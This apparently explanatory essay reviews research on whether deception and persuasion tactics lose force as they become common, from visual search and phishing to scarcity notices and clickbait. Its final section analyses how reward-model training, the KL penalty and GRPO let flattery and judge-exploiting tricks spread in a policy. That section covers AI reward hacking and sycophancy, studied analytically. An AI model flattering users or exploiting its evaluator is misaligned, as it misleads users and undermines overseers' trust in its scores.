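By the same reasoning, rare deceptions should succeed, because people who expect few lies need less evidence to believe what they are told. Visual search experiments, which don't involve persuasion, show how strong such an effect can be. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs, roughly as a baggage screener looks for knives. Participants missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained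 one, 16 per cent when one in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did. They reported a tool in only 0.03 per cent of the images without one.

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. Searchers who have seldom found a target need more evidence before reporting one, and they give up sooner on images that seem empty. Haste explains some of the misses, since searchers can catch some of their own mistakes when allowed to correct their last answer.

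The frequency of each target matters too. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches from a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. Thirty of these items each appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. Players found them only 27 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. By analogy, someone who deals with ordinary scams every day might still miss an unusual one, much as a crow overlooks the rarer form of its prey.

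Knowing about the effect does not seem to remove it. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* explains that people have little voluntary control over it, and that telling oneself a rare target matters is not enough. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues later tried, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. The only one that increased the detection of rare targets was short bursts of searching in which targets were common and searchers learned whether they had been right. It also increased false alarms, so at least part of the gain may have come from searchers being more willing to report a target.

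Feedback may cause people to miss rare targets more often. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, asked people to find a letter T among Ls, in blocks where 80 or 20 per cent of the displays contained one. The 106 participants who received feedback after every display missed more targets in the 20 per cent blocks and gave up sooner. Among another 98 who received no feedback, rarity had no reliable effect on misses. They reported more Ts that were not there, as if they suspected they were overlooking some.

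Cox's result, from a conference poster, is a reason to be cautious about extending the effect to deception, whose victims may not learn for years that they were fooled. When deception becomes less common, people without feedback might see it in more innocent messages. But a target in one display out of five is far more common than most frauds, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when deception is rare.

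### Rare attacks by email

In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) tested the effect in a setting closer to real deception. Each participant did simulated clerical work with 300 emails containing sensitive personal information, of which 3, 15 or 60 (1, 5 or 20 per cent) were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1 per cent rate. Accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of the attack rate, so each halving of the rate reduced accuracy by about the same amount.

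The evidence is thin, however. Kaspersky's *Phishing psychology* (2019), a security company's account of the experiment, reports a sample of 33 students. If the three groups were equal in size, the 1 per cent group saw only 33 attacks in total. It is also unclear whether the 20 per cent group did better because attacks were a larger share of their mail or because they had more practice. Everyone handled 300 emails, so the 20 per cent group saw twenty times as many attacks as the 1 per cent group.

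Sawyer and Hancock describe a "prevalence paradox", in which a filter that stops most attacks leaves employees less able to catch those that get through. Attackers might deliberately send fewer messages to produce the same effect. The filter can still make employees safer overall. In a hypothetical case where it cuts the attacks on one employee from 60 to 3, but the success rate of each rises from 10 to 40 per cent, successful attacks fall from 6 to 1.2.

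### Believing by default

Searchers in these visual experiments know they are looking for something, whereas most people who read an email or listen to a colleague are not looking for a lie. According to Levine's *truth-default theory*, people passively accept what others tell them unless something makes them suspicious, and they often don't consider the possibility of deception.

In a typical experiment on lie detection, participants hear a mixture of truths and lies and say which is which. They are right about 54 per cent of the time, slightly better than chance. But being asked to judge makes them think about lying. Levine argues that without this prompt, people notice almost no lies as they hear them. In his favourite example, a research assistant poses as another participant in an experiment, and the real participants almost never suspect it.

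By this account, a rare deception works because it gives nobody a reason to start checking. A common tactic is more likely to have been the subject of a newspaper report or a friend's story about losing money, either of which can trigger checking. Because laboratory tasks put participants on guard, they may underestimate how well rare tactics work.

Believing people by default is often reasonable. Levine points out that most communication is honest and that a few prolific liars tell most of the lies. He argues that trust works well where most people are honest and being fooled does little harm, while suspicion is useful where deception is widespread or dangerous. Predators face a similar tradeoff with mimics, but they weigh the risk of each attack, while a trusting listener believes without weighing the risk at all.

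Once people start checking, they can detect deception more accurately than the 54 per cent figure suggests. In much of the research, participants judge strangers by their manner, which reveals little. Accuracy improves when people can compare a statement with facts, consider the speaker's motives and draw on what they already know. Which? exposed the London hotel's misleading notice by checking the hotel's other listings.

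### A formula that holds potency constant

Levine and Park devised a formula for the accuracy people should achieve when lies are more or less common:

accuracy = (accuracy on truths × share of truths) + (accuracy on lies × share of lies)

Suppose people correctly judge 70 per cent of truths and 40 per cent of lies. Their overall accuracy is 67 per cent when nine messages in ten are true, 55 per cent when half are, and 43 per cent when one in ten is. Accuracy changes only because the proportion of true messages does. A lie succeeds 60 per cent of the time in all three cases. The formula assumes that this success rate, q(p), is constant, so it cannot by itself show whether deception becomes less effective as it becomes more common.

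The assumption has some support. In *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*, Levine, Clare and colleagues varied the share of lies in three experiments with 120, 205 and 243 participants. In each experiment, accuracy rose in a straight line with the share of truths, whether the judges took part in the conversation or only watched. Judges who adjusted perfectly to the share of lies, with a d′ of 1 as in the earlier illustration, would instead be right 81 per cent of the time when lies made up one fifth or four fifths of the messages, and only 69 per cent when they made up half.

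But people who have no chance to discover how common lies are would probably also produce a straight line. Levine's own account implies that the rates should change once they do discover it, because he holds that evidence can trigger suspicion, which makes people better at judging lies and worse at judging truths. If people uncover more lies where lies are more common, suspicion should grow there and potency should fall. The formula could then be accurate for a short laboratory experiment but inaccurate for a market where people have dealt with the same trick for years.

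Street and Richardson (2014), in *Lies, Damn Lies, and Expectations*, told participants that 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the speakers would be truthful. Participants gave a running judgment while each speaker talked and a final verdict at the end. The percentage they were given influenced their early judgments, but all three groups leaned towards belief as the statement went on. In their final verdicts, people who expected mostly truths showed a bias towards "truth", but those who expected mostly lies showed no matching bias towards "lie". If participants told 20 per cent had used that figure fully, with little else to go on, they would have called most of the speakers liars.

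That result suggests that telling people a percentage does little to make them suspicious of the person in front of them. It may not apply to someone who has lost money to the same trick twice. Street (2015) proposes that people adapt their judgments to the situation when the speaker gives them few clues. If so, potency would fall as lies became common.

Most lie-detection experiments use equal numbers of truths and lies, a practice that *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) describes as ubiquitous. They therefore measure q(p) at only one value of p and cannot distinguish between these views. Comparing groups that encounter lies at different rates would be more informative, provided that participants could learn over many messages how often they had been deceived.

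## Which persuasion tactics have worn out and which have not

To show that a tactic has worn out because it became common, researchers would need to measure its effect on behaviour repeatedly as it spread, and rule out other changes over the same period. For example, a hotel site could show "Only 2 rooms left" to a random half of its visitors every spring for five years, while researchers counted how many rival sites used the same notice. If the notice added fewer bookings each year as it spread, its growing use could be the cause. But the site's customers might also have changed, or a recession might have reduced demand for rooms.

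A second trial alongside the first would help. Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026) point out in *TEA-Time* that a randomised trial measures an effect only at the time it is run. They show how to predict a treatment's later effect from trials of other treatments at both dates, assuming that time scales the effects of different treatments in the same way. A tactic that weakened because it had become common would break that assumption, so researchers could look for such weakening by testing whether the assumption holds.

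Suppose the notice and an offer of free breakfast each add 4 percentage points to bookings in the first year. Four years later, the breakfast adds 3 points and the notice adds 1. A general change in customers would have lowered both to 3 points, so the notice's further 2-point drop probably has a cause specific to the notice.

Experiments at LinkedIn and Google come closest to this standard. Most other evidence lacks repeated measurements, a measure of behaviour, or a record of how common the tactic was.

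### What people say about scarcity claims

Simon Shaw, the market researcher who interviewed Chris, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,102 British adults in February 2019. Respondents imagined booking a hotel for the following week and saw nine real claims from an unnamed booking site. Some were scarcity claims, and others used *social proof*, evidence of what other people are doing, such as "16 other people viewed this room".

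According to Behavioral Scientist, 65 per cent of participants read the claims as sales pressure, and 49 per cent said they were likely to distrust the company. Thirty-four per cent reacted with negative emotion, choosing words such as "contempt" and "disgust" from a list. Only 16 per cent said they believed the claims.

Many of the other 84 per cent neither believed nor disbelieved the claims. Shaw's *Are people becoming wise to the nudge?* gives a fuller breakdown, in which some figures differ from the article's by a point: 47 per cent called the claims untruthful, 15 per cent called them truthful and 38 per cent took neither view. An unsure traveller may still hurry, because booking an hour early does her little harm and losing the last room might spoil her trip.

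The survey cannot show a decline, because Shaw asked these questions only once. The British may have been just as sceptical ten years earlier. Participants described their reactions to an imaginary booking. Everyone saw the claims, so there was no comparison group that saw a plain page. Nine claims in a row may also feel more like pressure than a single claim would. Shaw's employer, Trinity McQueen, is a consultancy with a commercial interest in how companies use such tactics.

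Shaw based his inference that people had learned from experience partly on comments such as "it's what they do to tempt you". He also compared the hotel scenario with one in which a site used an aggressive default to sell an extra with a £512 flight to New York. In the flight scenario, 48 per cent felt pressured, fewer than he had expected. He suggested that people book hotels often enough to get used to the tactics. He may be right, but the two scenarios also differed in price, product and tactics.

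### What shoppers do when stock is low

People who say they distrust a notice may still act on it. *Disclosing Product Availability in Online Retail* compared products on which a retailer began to show low-stock notices with similar products on which it did not. The notices raised hourly sales by 13.6 per cent and the rate of returns by 17.0 per cent. Sales net of returns still rose by 12.5 per cent. IESE, a business school, suggests that the notices may push customers into impulse purchases that don't suit their needs.

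By contrast, *The impact of disclosing inventory‐scarcity messages on sales in online retailing* reports that scarcity messages reduced sales and that a 1 per cent price cut raised daily sales by about 3 per cent.

The largest of these studies was a field experiment with more than 840,000 customers of Instacart, whose workers collect groceries from shops for them. *Disclosing Low Product Availability* found that customers were 25 per cent less likely to buy an item when Instacart told them it was running low. The same information may hurry a hotel guest into booking, but Instacart customers presumably doubted that the worker would find the item. Customers who were told about low stock spent 5.8 per cent more over the long term, partly because fewer orders went wrong.

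The notices had more effect on customers whose earlier orders had more often arrived with items missing, so bad luck seems to have made a true warning more persuasive. The notices also had more effect on newer Instacart customers.

None of these studies varied how common low-stock notices were, so none measured whether the notices become less effective as more shops use them. Their results also show that the effect of a notice can differ in size and even direction between shops that use it in the same year, so comparing an old study of one retailer with a new study of another can be misleading.

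### Repeated advertising

Research on repetition is usually about one person's exposure to one advertisement. *Advertising Repetition* (2015), a meta-analysis, found that people in experiments liked an advertisement most after about ten exposures, and that their recall of it was still rising at the eighth. The first few repetitions therefore help the advertiser, and the later decline in liking looks like boredom with a particular message rather than resistance to a tactic. Liking and recall also don't directly measure buying.

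In *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019) varied how many ads of all kinds LinkedIn members saw in the mobile app, randomly assigning about a million members to each of several ad densities. The minimum gap between ads ranged from 3 to 9, and the usual setting was 6. They reported the results after the experiment had run for about three months. Ad quality stayed the same across groups, and seasonal changes affected all of them.

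When a feed contains more ads, people may immediately click on a smaller share of them, before they have learned anything. To separate this effect from learning, Yan and colleagues used another group of about 50 million members, who saw the usual density of ads except on a random 0.42 per cent of occasions, when they saw a different density. These members therefore saw the crowded feed without being used to it. In a hypothetical example, if they clicked on 1 per cent of its ads and members used to a crowded feed clicked on 0.97 per cent, learning would explain a relative fall of 3 per cent in the click rate.

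Members who were used to seeing many ads did click less, and those used to few clicked more. Both differences were much smaller than the immediate effect of changing the number of ads, though most of the long-term effects had not levelled off after three months. Daily users soon settled into a new pattern, while people who rarely opened LinkedIn took longer. Revenue still rose with the number of ads, so LinkedIn could gain by adding more even though each one became slightly less effective. This is consistent with the curve of total successes in the first section.

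This experiment has a randomised comparison, a measure of behaviour and results over time. However, members in a crowded group saw more ads, and ads also made up a larger share of their feed, so the experiment does not show which mattered. Their experience elsewhere online did not change, so the results show only how people respond when one company advertises to them more often. The response might be stronger if every company did.

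Google found similar learning on its search page. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes a test in which two groups see different ads for months and then both see the same ones. Any remaining difference in clicking must come from what people saw earlier. In ten such comparisons, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly. Partly because of these studies, Google halved the number of ads on its mobile pages over two years, and reported that this helped users and the business.

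In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) attribute this learning mainly to the quality of the ads that people had previously seen or clicked, rather than to frequency. Poor ads taught people to ignore later ones, and good ads taught them to click more. Similarly, the share of harmless animals among those with a warning pattern affects how predators respond to it.

Evidence about the whole market is weaker. Infolinks (2014), an advertising company, calls "banner blindness" an epidemic and cites an average response rate of 0.1 per cent for banner ads in both 2011 and 2012. The rate is low, but two equal figures do not show a decline. A series going back to the 1990s would be more useful, although web users, screens and ad placements have all changed since then.

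Korkames, Stanley and Stremersch (2025), in *Meta-analysis of advertising effectiveness*, combined 538 estimates from 40 studies of advertising *elasticity*, the percentage change in sales that goes with a 1 per cent change in advertising. Their overall long-term estimate is 0.03, so 10 per cent more advertising goes with about 0.3 per cent more sales. They found no decline in effectiveness over time, and if anything a slight increase, whereas a 2011 meta-analysis had concluded that advertising became less effective.

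They did find that successive meta-analyses had reported smaller effects, but they attribute this largely to better statistical methods. Comparing only the headline figures could therefore give the false impression that advertising is wearing out. Steady elasticities, however, do not show that any single tactic has stayed effective, because advertisers can replace worn-out tactics. They have also moved money to the internet, where Korkames and colleagues found the highest elasticities.

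### Fundraising emails and headlines

Barack Obama's 2012 presidential campaign raised most of its $690 million in online donations through emails. Staff wrote as many as 18 versions of a message, tested them on some subscribers and sent the winner to tens of millions more. One subject line, "I will be outspent", beat 17 others and brought in more than $2.6 million, according to Bloomberg Businessweek (2012). Mild swearing also did well, but these successes did not last. "Eventually the novelty wore off, and we had to go back and retest," recalled Amelia Showalter, the campaign's head of digital analytics.

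Some of this decline would have happened even if recipients had not grown tired. Suppose all 18 versions are equally good and 2 per cent of recipients would donate in response to any of them. If the campaign tries each version on 5,000 people, luck alone will give the winner a rate of about 2.4 per cent on average. When the campaign next uses that line, its rate will probably fall back towards 2 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, but any campaign that keeps picking winners from small tests will see their response rates fall. Showalter's team may have allowed for this, but the published recollections include no figures for the same line over time.

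The subject line "Hey" did last. Toby Fallsgraff, the Obama campaign's email director, thought it was probably the best one over the whole campaign. He also said the data showed no harm from sending more emails. In MediaPost's *Obama Campaign Email Efforts Marked By Continual Testing*, he describes novelty as potentially "highly effective" but also "highly fleeting". His account is about emails sent to the campaign's own subscribers, so it is mainly evidence about individual exposure.

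The style spread after 2012. Good Morning America reports that House and Senate campaigns copied Obama's chatty subject lines and that, "by all accounts", the lines worked. Those accounts came from people in the business and do not show how well the lines worked before and after rivals adopted them, but they are a reason to doubt that copying made the style useless.

The news site Upworthy became famous in the early 2010s for *curiosity gap* headlines, which hold back the main point so that people will click to learn it. According to Upworthy, other publishers copied the style until it lost its novelty and went out of favour around 2014.

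Upworthy's decline has another likely cause, however. At its peak the site reached as many as 85 million people a month, according to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *Who's Attracted to a Clickbait Headline?*. Facebook then noticed that people spent less time on clickbait stories and began showing them less often. *The (Null) Effects of Clickbait Headlines* (2019) dates this change to November 2013 and says that Upworthy's business collapsed afterwards. A headline that Facebook shows less often gets fewer clicks even if it tempts everyone who sees it. The change was a shared defence, like an email filter, and it may have protected readers who would still have clicked.

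Upworthy's own tests avoid part of this problem because they compared headlines among people who had already reached the site's stories or pages. PsyPost's *A particular type of language boosts online news consumption, study suggests* describes an analysis in which emotional headlines still attracted extra clicks, but fewer as the novelty of Upworthy's methods wore off. The tests measured behaviour repeatedly, though the audience and the subjects of the stories could have changed over the same years.

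Publishers still use clickbait headlines. Max Planck Society's *Online headlines shift from concise to click-worthy* reports that online headlines have grown steadily longer and contain more question words and pronouns, which are typical of clickbait. Such headlines may still work well, or publishers may keep using them only because none would gain by stopping first. *When curiosity gaps backfire* (Aubin Le Quéré and Matias, 2025) reports that lab and field experiments conflict on whether curiosity gaps work at all.

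### A technique from 1975 that still works

In the *door-in-the-face* technique, the sender makes a large request that the other person will refuse, then makes the smaller request that the sender wanted all along. In 1975 Robert Cialdini and colleagues asked students at Arizona State University to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for two hours. Some had first refused to volunteer at a detention centre for two hours a week over at least two years. They were much more likely to agree to the zoo trip than students who had heard only that request.

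Genschow, Westfal and colleagues (2021), in *Does social psychology persist over half a century?*, repeated Cialdini's experiment in Germany and found similar rates of agreement. They approached 410 people on the University of Cologne's campus, compared with 72 in the original, according to SPSP's *Do social psychology findings persist over time*. People who had first refused an extreme request agreed to a small one more often than people who had first heard a different small request, so the extra agreement did not come just from asking twice. Cialdini's explanation is that people see the smaller request as a concession and feel they should make one in return.

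This is good evidence that a well-known tactic can keep working for 45 years, but weaker evidence about the effect of prevalence. Nobody measured how often students encountered the technique in Arizona in 1975 or in Cologne decades later. Hagglers have long opened with a price they did not expect to get, so the technique may already have been common when Cialdini tested it. If its prevalence hardly changed, its potency would stay the same whatever the shape of q(p). Psychology courses have made the technique better known, but perhaps few of the people approached had taken one.

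The Cologne replication also measured agreement rather than action. University at Buffalo's *Famous 'Door-In-The-Face' Persuasion Strategy Results in Verbal, But Not Behavioral Compliance* (2012) describes a meta-analysis by Feeley, Anker and Aloe, which found that the technique gets promises much more reliably than it gets money. FORRT's *Reciprocal concessions procedure for inducing compliance*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists no other replication of the 1975 study.

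The replication succeeded, so the technique must still work on at least some people. A failure would have been harder to interpret, because it could have meant that the technique had worn out, had never worked or did not suit German students.

### Frauds and illusions that survive exposure

In an *advance-fee fraud*, a stranger promises a large sum of money, such as an inheritance, and asks for a smaller payment to release it. Victims who pay never receive the promised sum. The fraud circulated by post long before email, and many people now delete such messages on sight. It survives partly because new potential victims keep appearing.

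A simple model shows how this works. Each year, a fraction w of the people who do not know the fraud learn about it, and newcomers who have never heard of it replace a fraction t of the population. The share of people who know the fraud, k, stops changing when as many people learn of it as informed people leave:

w(1 − k) = tk, so k = w/(w + t)

With illustrative values of 20 per cent for w and 5 per cent for t, 80 per cent of people eventually know the fraud. If t is 50 per cent, only 29 per cent do. If a message fools 5 per cent of the people who do not know the fraud and nobody who does, its potency settles at 1 per cent in the stable population (t = 5 per cent) and 3.6 per cent in the changing one (t = 50 per cent). If w rises as the fraud spreads, the message loses potency in both populations, but newcomers keep restoring some of it.

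The fraud may survive even at a very low potency. If a million emails cost £50 and each victim loses £500, again with chosen numbers, the sender breaks even when one message in ten million succeeds. The fraud's survival therefore shows that it can still be profitable, but not that it works as well as it used to. Victims may also be too ashamed to tell anyone, which slows the spread of warnings and keeps w low.

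Some perceptual illusions persist for another reason, which is that knowing about them does not change how things look. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, one line ends in arrowheads and another of equal length ends in reversed arrowheads, and the second looks longer. It still looks longer to someone who has measured both and knows they are equal.

A seller can exploit an illusion in the same way, for example by serving drinks in tall, narrow glasses, which seem to hold more than short, wide ones. A customer who knows this can check the volume on the menu. If she chooses by eye, she will probably make the same mistake as everyone else, despite knowing about the illusion.

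Some persuasion tactics may be similarly resilient. Shaw asked survey participants how much they would donate to a friend's charity run. Those who saw larger gifts from other people on the fundraising page offered £17.52 on average, compared with £8.46 for the rest. Among the 13 per cent who had heard of behavioural economics, the figures were £21.99 and £9.35. This subgroup had only about 200 people, and they may not have understood the subject. The amounts were also intended donations, not actual ones. Still, the same sample that doubted the hotel claims showed no sign of immunity to this tactic.

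### Tactics that gain from being common

Some tactics become more effective as they spread, which biologists call *positive frequency dependence*. Social proof can work like this because each person it persuades adds to the evidence that persuades the next. A fundraising page that shows large gifts may persuade a visitor to give more, which gives the page another large gift to show. A queue outside a restaurant may attract people who make it longer.

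A true report that many people donate or queue can become more persuasive as more people do so. This is different from more senders using social proof. If every booking site says that 16 other people are viewing a room, the claim doesn't help a traveller choose between rooms, and she may begin to doubt it. False reports of popularity therefore become less persuasive as they multiply.

People tend to judge a statement as truer when they have seen or heard it before, which psychologists call the *illusory truth effect*. A rumour may therefore become easier to believe as more people pass it on. Someone who hears it from three friends may also count them as three separate witnesses, even if all three read the same post. But repetition does not necessarily work better when more people use it as a tactic. If a hundred companies each repeat their own slogan, they compete for the same attention.

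An honest tactic can also become more valuable to each sender as other honest senders adopt it. Suppose half of all hotels are clean, and only clean ones can get a hygiene certificate. If one clean hotel in ten displays it, a traveller who sees no certificate should put the chance that the hotel is clean at 47 per cent. If nine in ten display it, that chance falls to 9 per cent. In both cases a traveller who sees the certificate can be sure the hotel is clean, so its potency has not changed, but a clean hotel loses far more by not having one. If dirty hotels could forge the certificate, it would begin to weaken, as true low-stock notices are weakened by false ones.

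### When a prevalence cost appears

These cases suggest four conditions for a tactic to weaken as people learn to recognise it: people get feedback that teaches them about the tactic, the tactic has a recognisable form, people have a motive to resist it, and the population changes slowly enough for the learning to build up.

A formula shows how these conditions combine. As before, k is the share of receivers who know the tactic. Let r be the probability that someone who knows it recognises it in a new encounter, and m the probability that they resist it once they have recognised it. If the tactic fails whenever someone resists and otherwise works as it did when it was new, then

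q(p) = q(0) × (1 − k × r × m)

and the prevalence cost is q(0) × k × r × m, provided that people learned about the tactic because it had spread. With illustrative values of 60 per cent for q(0), 80 per cent for k and 50 per cent for both r and m, the cost is 12 percentage points. If k, r or m is zero, there is no cost, however common the tactic becomes. The formula leaves out general distrust and filters, which can defeat a tactic without the receiver recognising it.

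Feedback makes a tactic less effective only if it shows people that they were wrong to comply. Google's users clicked more after seeing good ads, and Instacart's customers took low-stock notices more seriously after receiving incomplete orders. A student who agrees to the zoo trip never finds out that the first request was a decoy. Travellers rarely learn how full a hotel was either, but a tactic's spread can provide feedback, because they can notice that improbably many hotels claim to be nearly full. Chris seems to have reasoned this way.

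A fixed form makes a tactic easier to recognise. *The Pervasiveness of Text Advertising Blindness* reports that people looking for something on a web page tend to ignore text ads, even when the ads would help them. Swapping the positions of the ads and the navigation menu did not remove the habit, so position cannot have been the only clue. The email subject line "Hey" is harder to guard against because it looks like a message from a friend. Subscribers who ignored every such subject line would miss real messages, much as a predator that avoids every warning pattern misses harmless prey. The door-in-the-face technique has no fixed wording for people to recognise.

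People also need a reason to resist. In Shaw's survey, 40 per cent agreed that being forced to do something makes them feel like doing the opposite. A hotel site that seems to rush its customers may provoke this response, but a friend raising money for charity probably does not. Shaw suggested that people do not expect such tactics when giving a small sum to a friend. Even someone who sees how the fundraising page works may be happy to give more.

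Turnover determines how much of this learning lasts. A supermarket that misleads its weekly customers will keep meeting people who remember the last time. An estate agent who misleads first-time buyers mostly meets new people, and those who learn the trick may not buy another home for ten years. The agent's tactic could be as common, recognisable and unwelcome as the supermarket's and still lose much less of its effect.

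## Whether training against a fixed evaluator carries a prevalence cost

A reward model is an extreme case of the turnover that protects the estate agent's tactic, because it keeps no record of the answers it has already scored. The argument that training imposes no prevalence cost has two premises:

1. The reward function does not change during a training run.
2. It scores each response on its own, whatever the policy writes in its other responses.

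If both are true, the thousandth use of a tactic earns the same reward as the first.

The policy's average reward on a prompt x is the sum, over all possible answers y, of π(y|x) × R(x, y), where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives answer y. Suppose a flattering opening adds b to the score of any answer, and the policy uses it in a share p of its answers. Flattery then adds bp to the average. If b is 2, for example, raising p from 1 to 2 per cent adds 0.02, as does raising it from 98 to 99 per cent. In the first section's example, total successes peaked at a prevalence of 60 per cent. Here flattery's contribution keeps rising until every answer begins with it, much as deceivers take over in McNally and Jackson's model when their success rate is constant.

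Human flatterers also risk their reputations. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on persuasion by language models, Jones and Bergen (2024) point out that these models do not face the social, emotional and reputational consequences that usually discourage people from deceiving.

Even if the evaluator does not learn, a tactic's average bonus can still fall as the tactic spreads to prompts that suit it less. Suppose flattery adds 2 to the score when someone asks for personal advice and 0.5 when someone asks for a recipe, and the two kinds of prompt are equally common. A policy that flatters only the advice-seekers earns an average bonus of 2 per use, and one that flatters everyone earns 1.25, although the bonus on each kind of prompt has not changed.

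Common tactics have an advantage in training because the policy learns only from answers it produces. In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) derive an equation for how outcome probabilities change during idealised training. If the only outcomes are using a tactic and not using it, and using it earns b more reward, the equation implies that the log odds of using it grow at a rate proportional to bp(1 − p), where p is the tactic's prevalence. This rate is about 25 times as high at a prevalence of 50 per cent as at 1 per cent.

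Sinha and colleagues conclude that the policy must eventually settle on very few outcomes, even if others earn just as much. But their equation predicts no further change once only equally rewarded outcomes remain, though chance could still eliminate some of them. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) similarly states that, without any restraint, the optimal policy puts all its probability on a single rewarded answer. That policy is optimal, but so is any mixture of top-scoring answers, since they all earn the same reward. The reward therefore gives the policy no reason to vary its answers.

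### The penalty for leaving the starting model

Engineers often restrain the policy with the penalty from the first section, which is β times the logarithm of how many times more probable an answer has become. They call it the *KL penalty* because the average of that logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

At the best compromise between reward and penalty, the policy cannot gain by moving a little probability from one answer to another. The reward minus the penalty must therefore be the same for every answer. Solving that condition gives

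π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) × exp(R(x, y)/β)

where π₀ is the starting model and ∝ means "is proportional to". *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the full derivation.

Suppose the starting model flatters in 1 per cent of its answers, flattery adds 2 to the score, all answers are otherwise equally good, and β is 0.25. Training multiplies the odds of flattery by exp(2/0.25) = exp(8), or about 2,981. The odds rise from 1 to 99 to about 30 to 1, so about 97 per cent of answers now flatter. A flattering answer then gains 2 and has a penalty of 1.14, for a net score of 0.86. A plain answer gains nothing, but training has made it much less probable, so its penalty is −0.86 and its net score is also 0.86.

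The outcome is very sensitive to β and to how often the starting model used the tactic. The bonus is 2 throughout this table.

| β | Final share if the tactic starts at 1% | Final share if it starts at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 0.07% |
| 0.5 | 36% | 0.5% |
| 0.25 | 97% | 23% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

These are the shares at the optimum, and a real training run may stop well before reaching it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, at the optimum, the penalty leaves some probability on every answer the starting model could give, so the tactic's share never quite reaches 100 per cent.

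Flattery remains equally effective throughout training, though the penalty can look like a prevalence cost. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a bonus of 2 means that a rater would prefer a flattering answer to an equally good plain one 88 per cent of the time, both at the beginning of training and at the end. After the penalty is subtracted, flattery's advantage over a plain answer falls from 2 when 1 per cent of answers use it to 0.85 when half do, and to zero at 97 per cent. Plotted against prevalence, these net values form a falling curve much like those for animals that lose their advantage as they become common.

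The penalty also doesn't depend on what anyone has learned, so it would be the same whether the raters had never been flattered or had heard the same compliment every day for years. It depends on how much the model has changed from its starting point, not on how common the tactic is. If the starting model already opened 60 per cent of its answers with flattery, keeping it at 60 per cent would incur no penalty, while raising it from 1 to 60 per cent would incur a penalty of 1.02 per flattering answer. Because the starting model learned from human writing, the penalty probably favours tactics that people already use a great deal, which is the opposite of a prevalence cost.

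Small differences in reward can also have a large effect on how common a tactic becomes. With β at 0.25, a reward advantage of 0.5 makes one tactic 7.4 times as common as another that started out equally common. With β at 0.05, it makes the tactic about 22,000 times as common. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) argues on similar grounds that penalties of this type cannot keep a policy's strategies balanced, because real rewards are rarely exactly equal. Some engineers leave the penalty out.

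### Scoring answers against each other

The second premise, that each response is rewarded independently, is not strictly true of many current training methods. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the policy generates several answers to the same prompt. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It then updates the policy using this relative score, called the *advantage*, which depends on the rewards of the other answers.

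*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) gives a formula for the advantage of an accepted answer when the judge either accepts or rejects each one. In a group of eight answers where the judge accepts a share *a*, the advantage is √(7(1 − *a*)/(8*a*)). The next table assumes that the judge accepts every answer that uses a certain tactic and rejects the rest.

| Answers using the tactic, out of 8 | Advantage of an answer that uses it | Advantage of an answer that does not |
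|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.47 | −0.35 |
| 4 | +0.94 | −0.94 |
| 7 | +0.35 | −2.47 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

The judge still accepts every answer that uses the tactic, so the middle column doesn't show the tactic becoming less effective. The largest penalty goes to an answer without it when the other seven use it. Once all eight answers use the tactic, none has an advantage over the others, so the policy learns nothing from the group and keeps using the tactic at the same rate. People who tire of a tactic begin to prefer messages without it, but nothing here pushes the policy away from it.

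Comparing answers in pairs gives the same result. Suppose each of eight answers is rewarded by the share of the other seven that it beats, and the judge always prefers an answer with the tactic to one without it and otherwise picks at random. An answer wins all its comparisons if it alone uses the tactic, and half of them on average if all eight use it. But as long as the group contains both kinds of answer, the average reward is 57 percentage points higher for those with the tactic.

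A trick that has taken over can still lose to one that the judge accepts more often. Lyu and colleagues ran four experiments in which they gave the policy two tricks and the judge accepted the more frequent one less often. The more frequent trick took over first in all four, and in three of them the other trick later replaced it. In the fourth, the policy had already stopped producing the better-accepted trick, so the first trick stayed. The tricks that were replaced had not become less acceptable to the judge.

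Relative scoring also makes an exploit more valuable where honest answers rarely succeed. Lyu and colleagues found that policies exploited the judge only on hard maths problems, where an exploit that the judge accepted received about 2.6 times as much advantage as on easy ones.

### Rewards for variety

Engineers can make a tactic less rewarding as it becomes common by adding a *diversity bonus*. Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each answer's reward by the share of the group that reached the same outcome. In a group of eight, an answer with a reward of 1 then receives 8 if its outcome is unique and 1 if all eight reach the same outcome. The second premise then fails, because the thousandth use of a tactic may well receive less reward than the first. At the balance point, each outcome's share is proportional to its original reward, so the policy uses two styles of answer with original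 rewards of 3 and 1 for 75 and 25 per cent of its answers.

This does penalize frequency, but its purpose is to preserve variety, and it would be the same if the evaluator had learned nothing. It reduces the reward for common correct answers as much as for common tricks. It also disappears as soon as the policy stops repeating itself, whereas a customer who has learned to distrust a sales line may still distrust it years after most sellers have dropped it.

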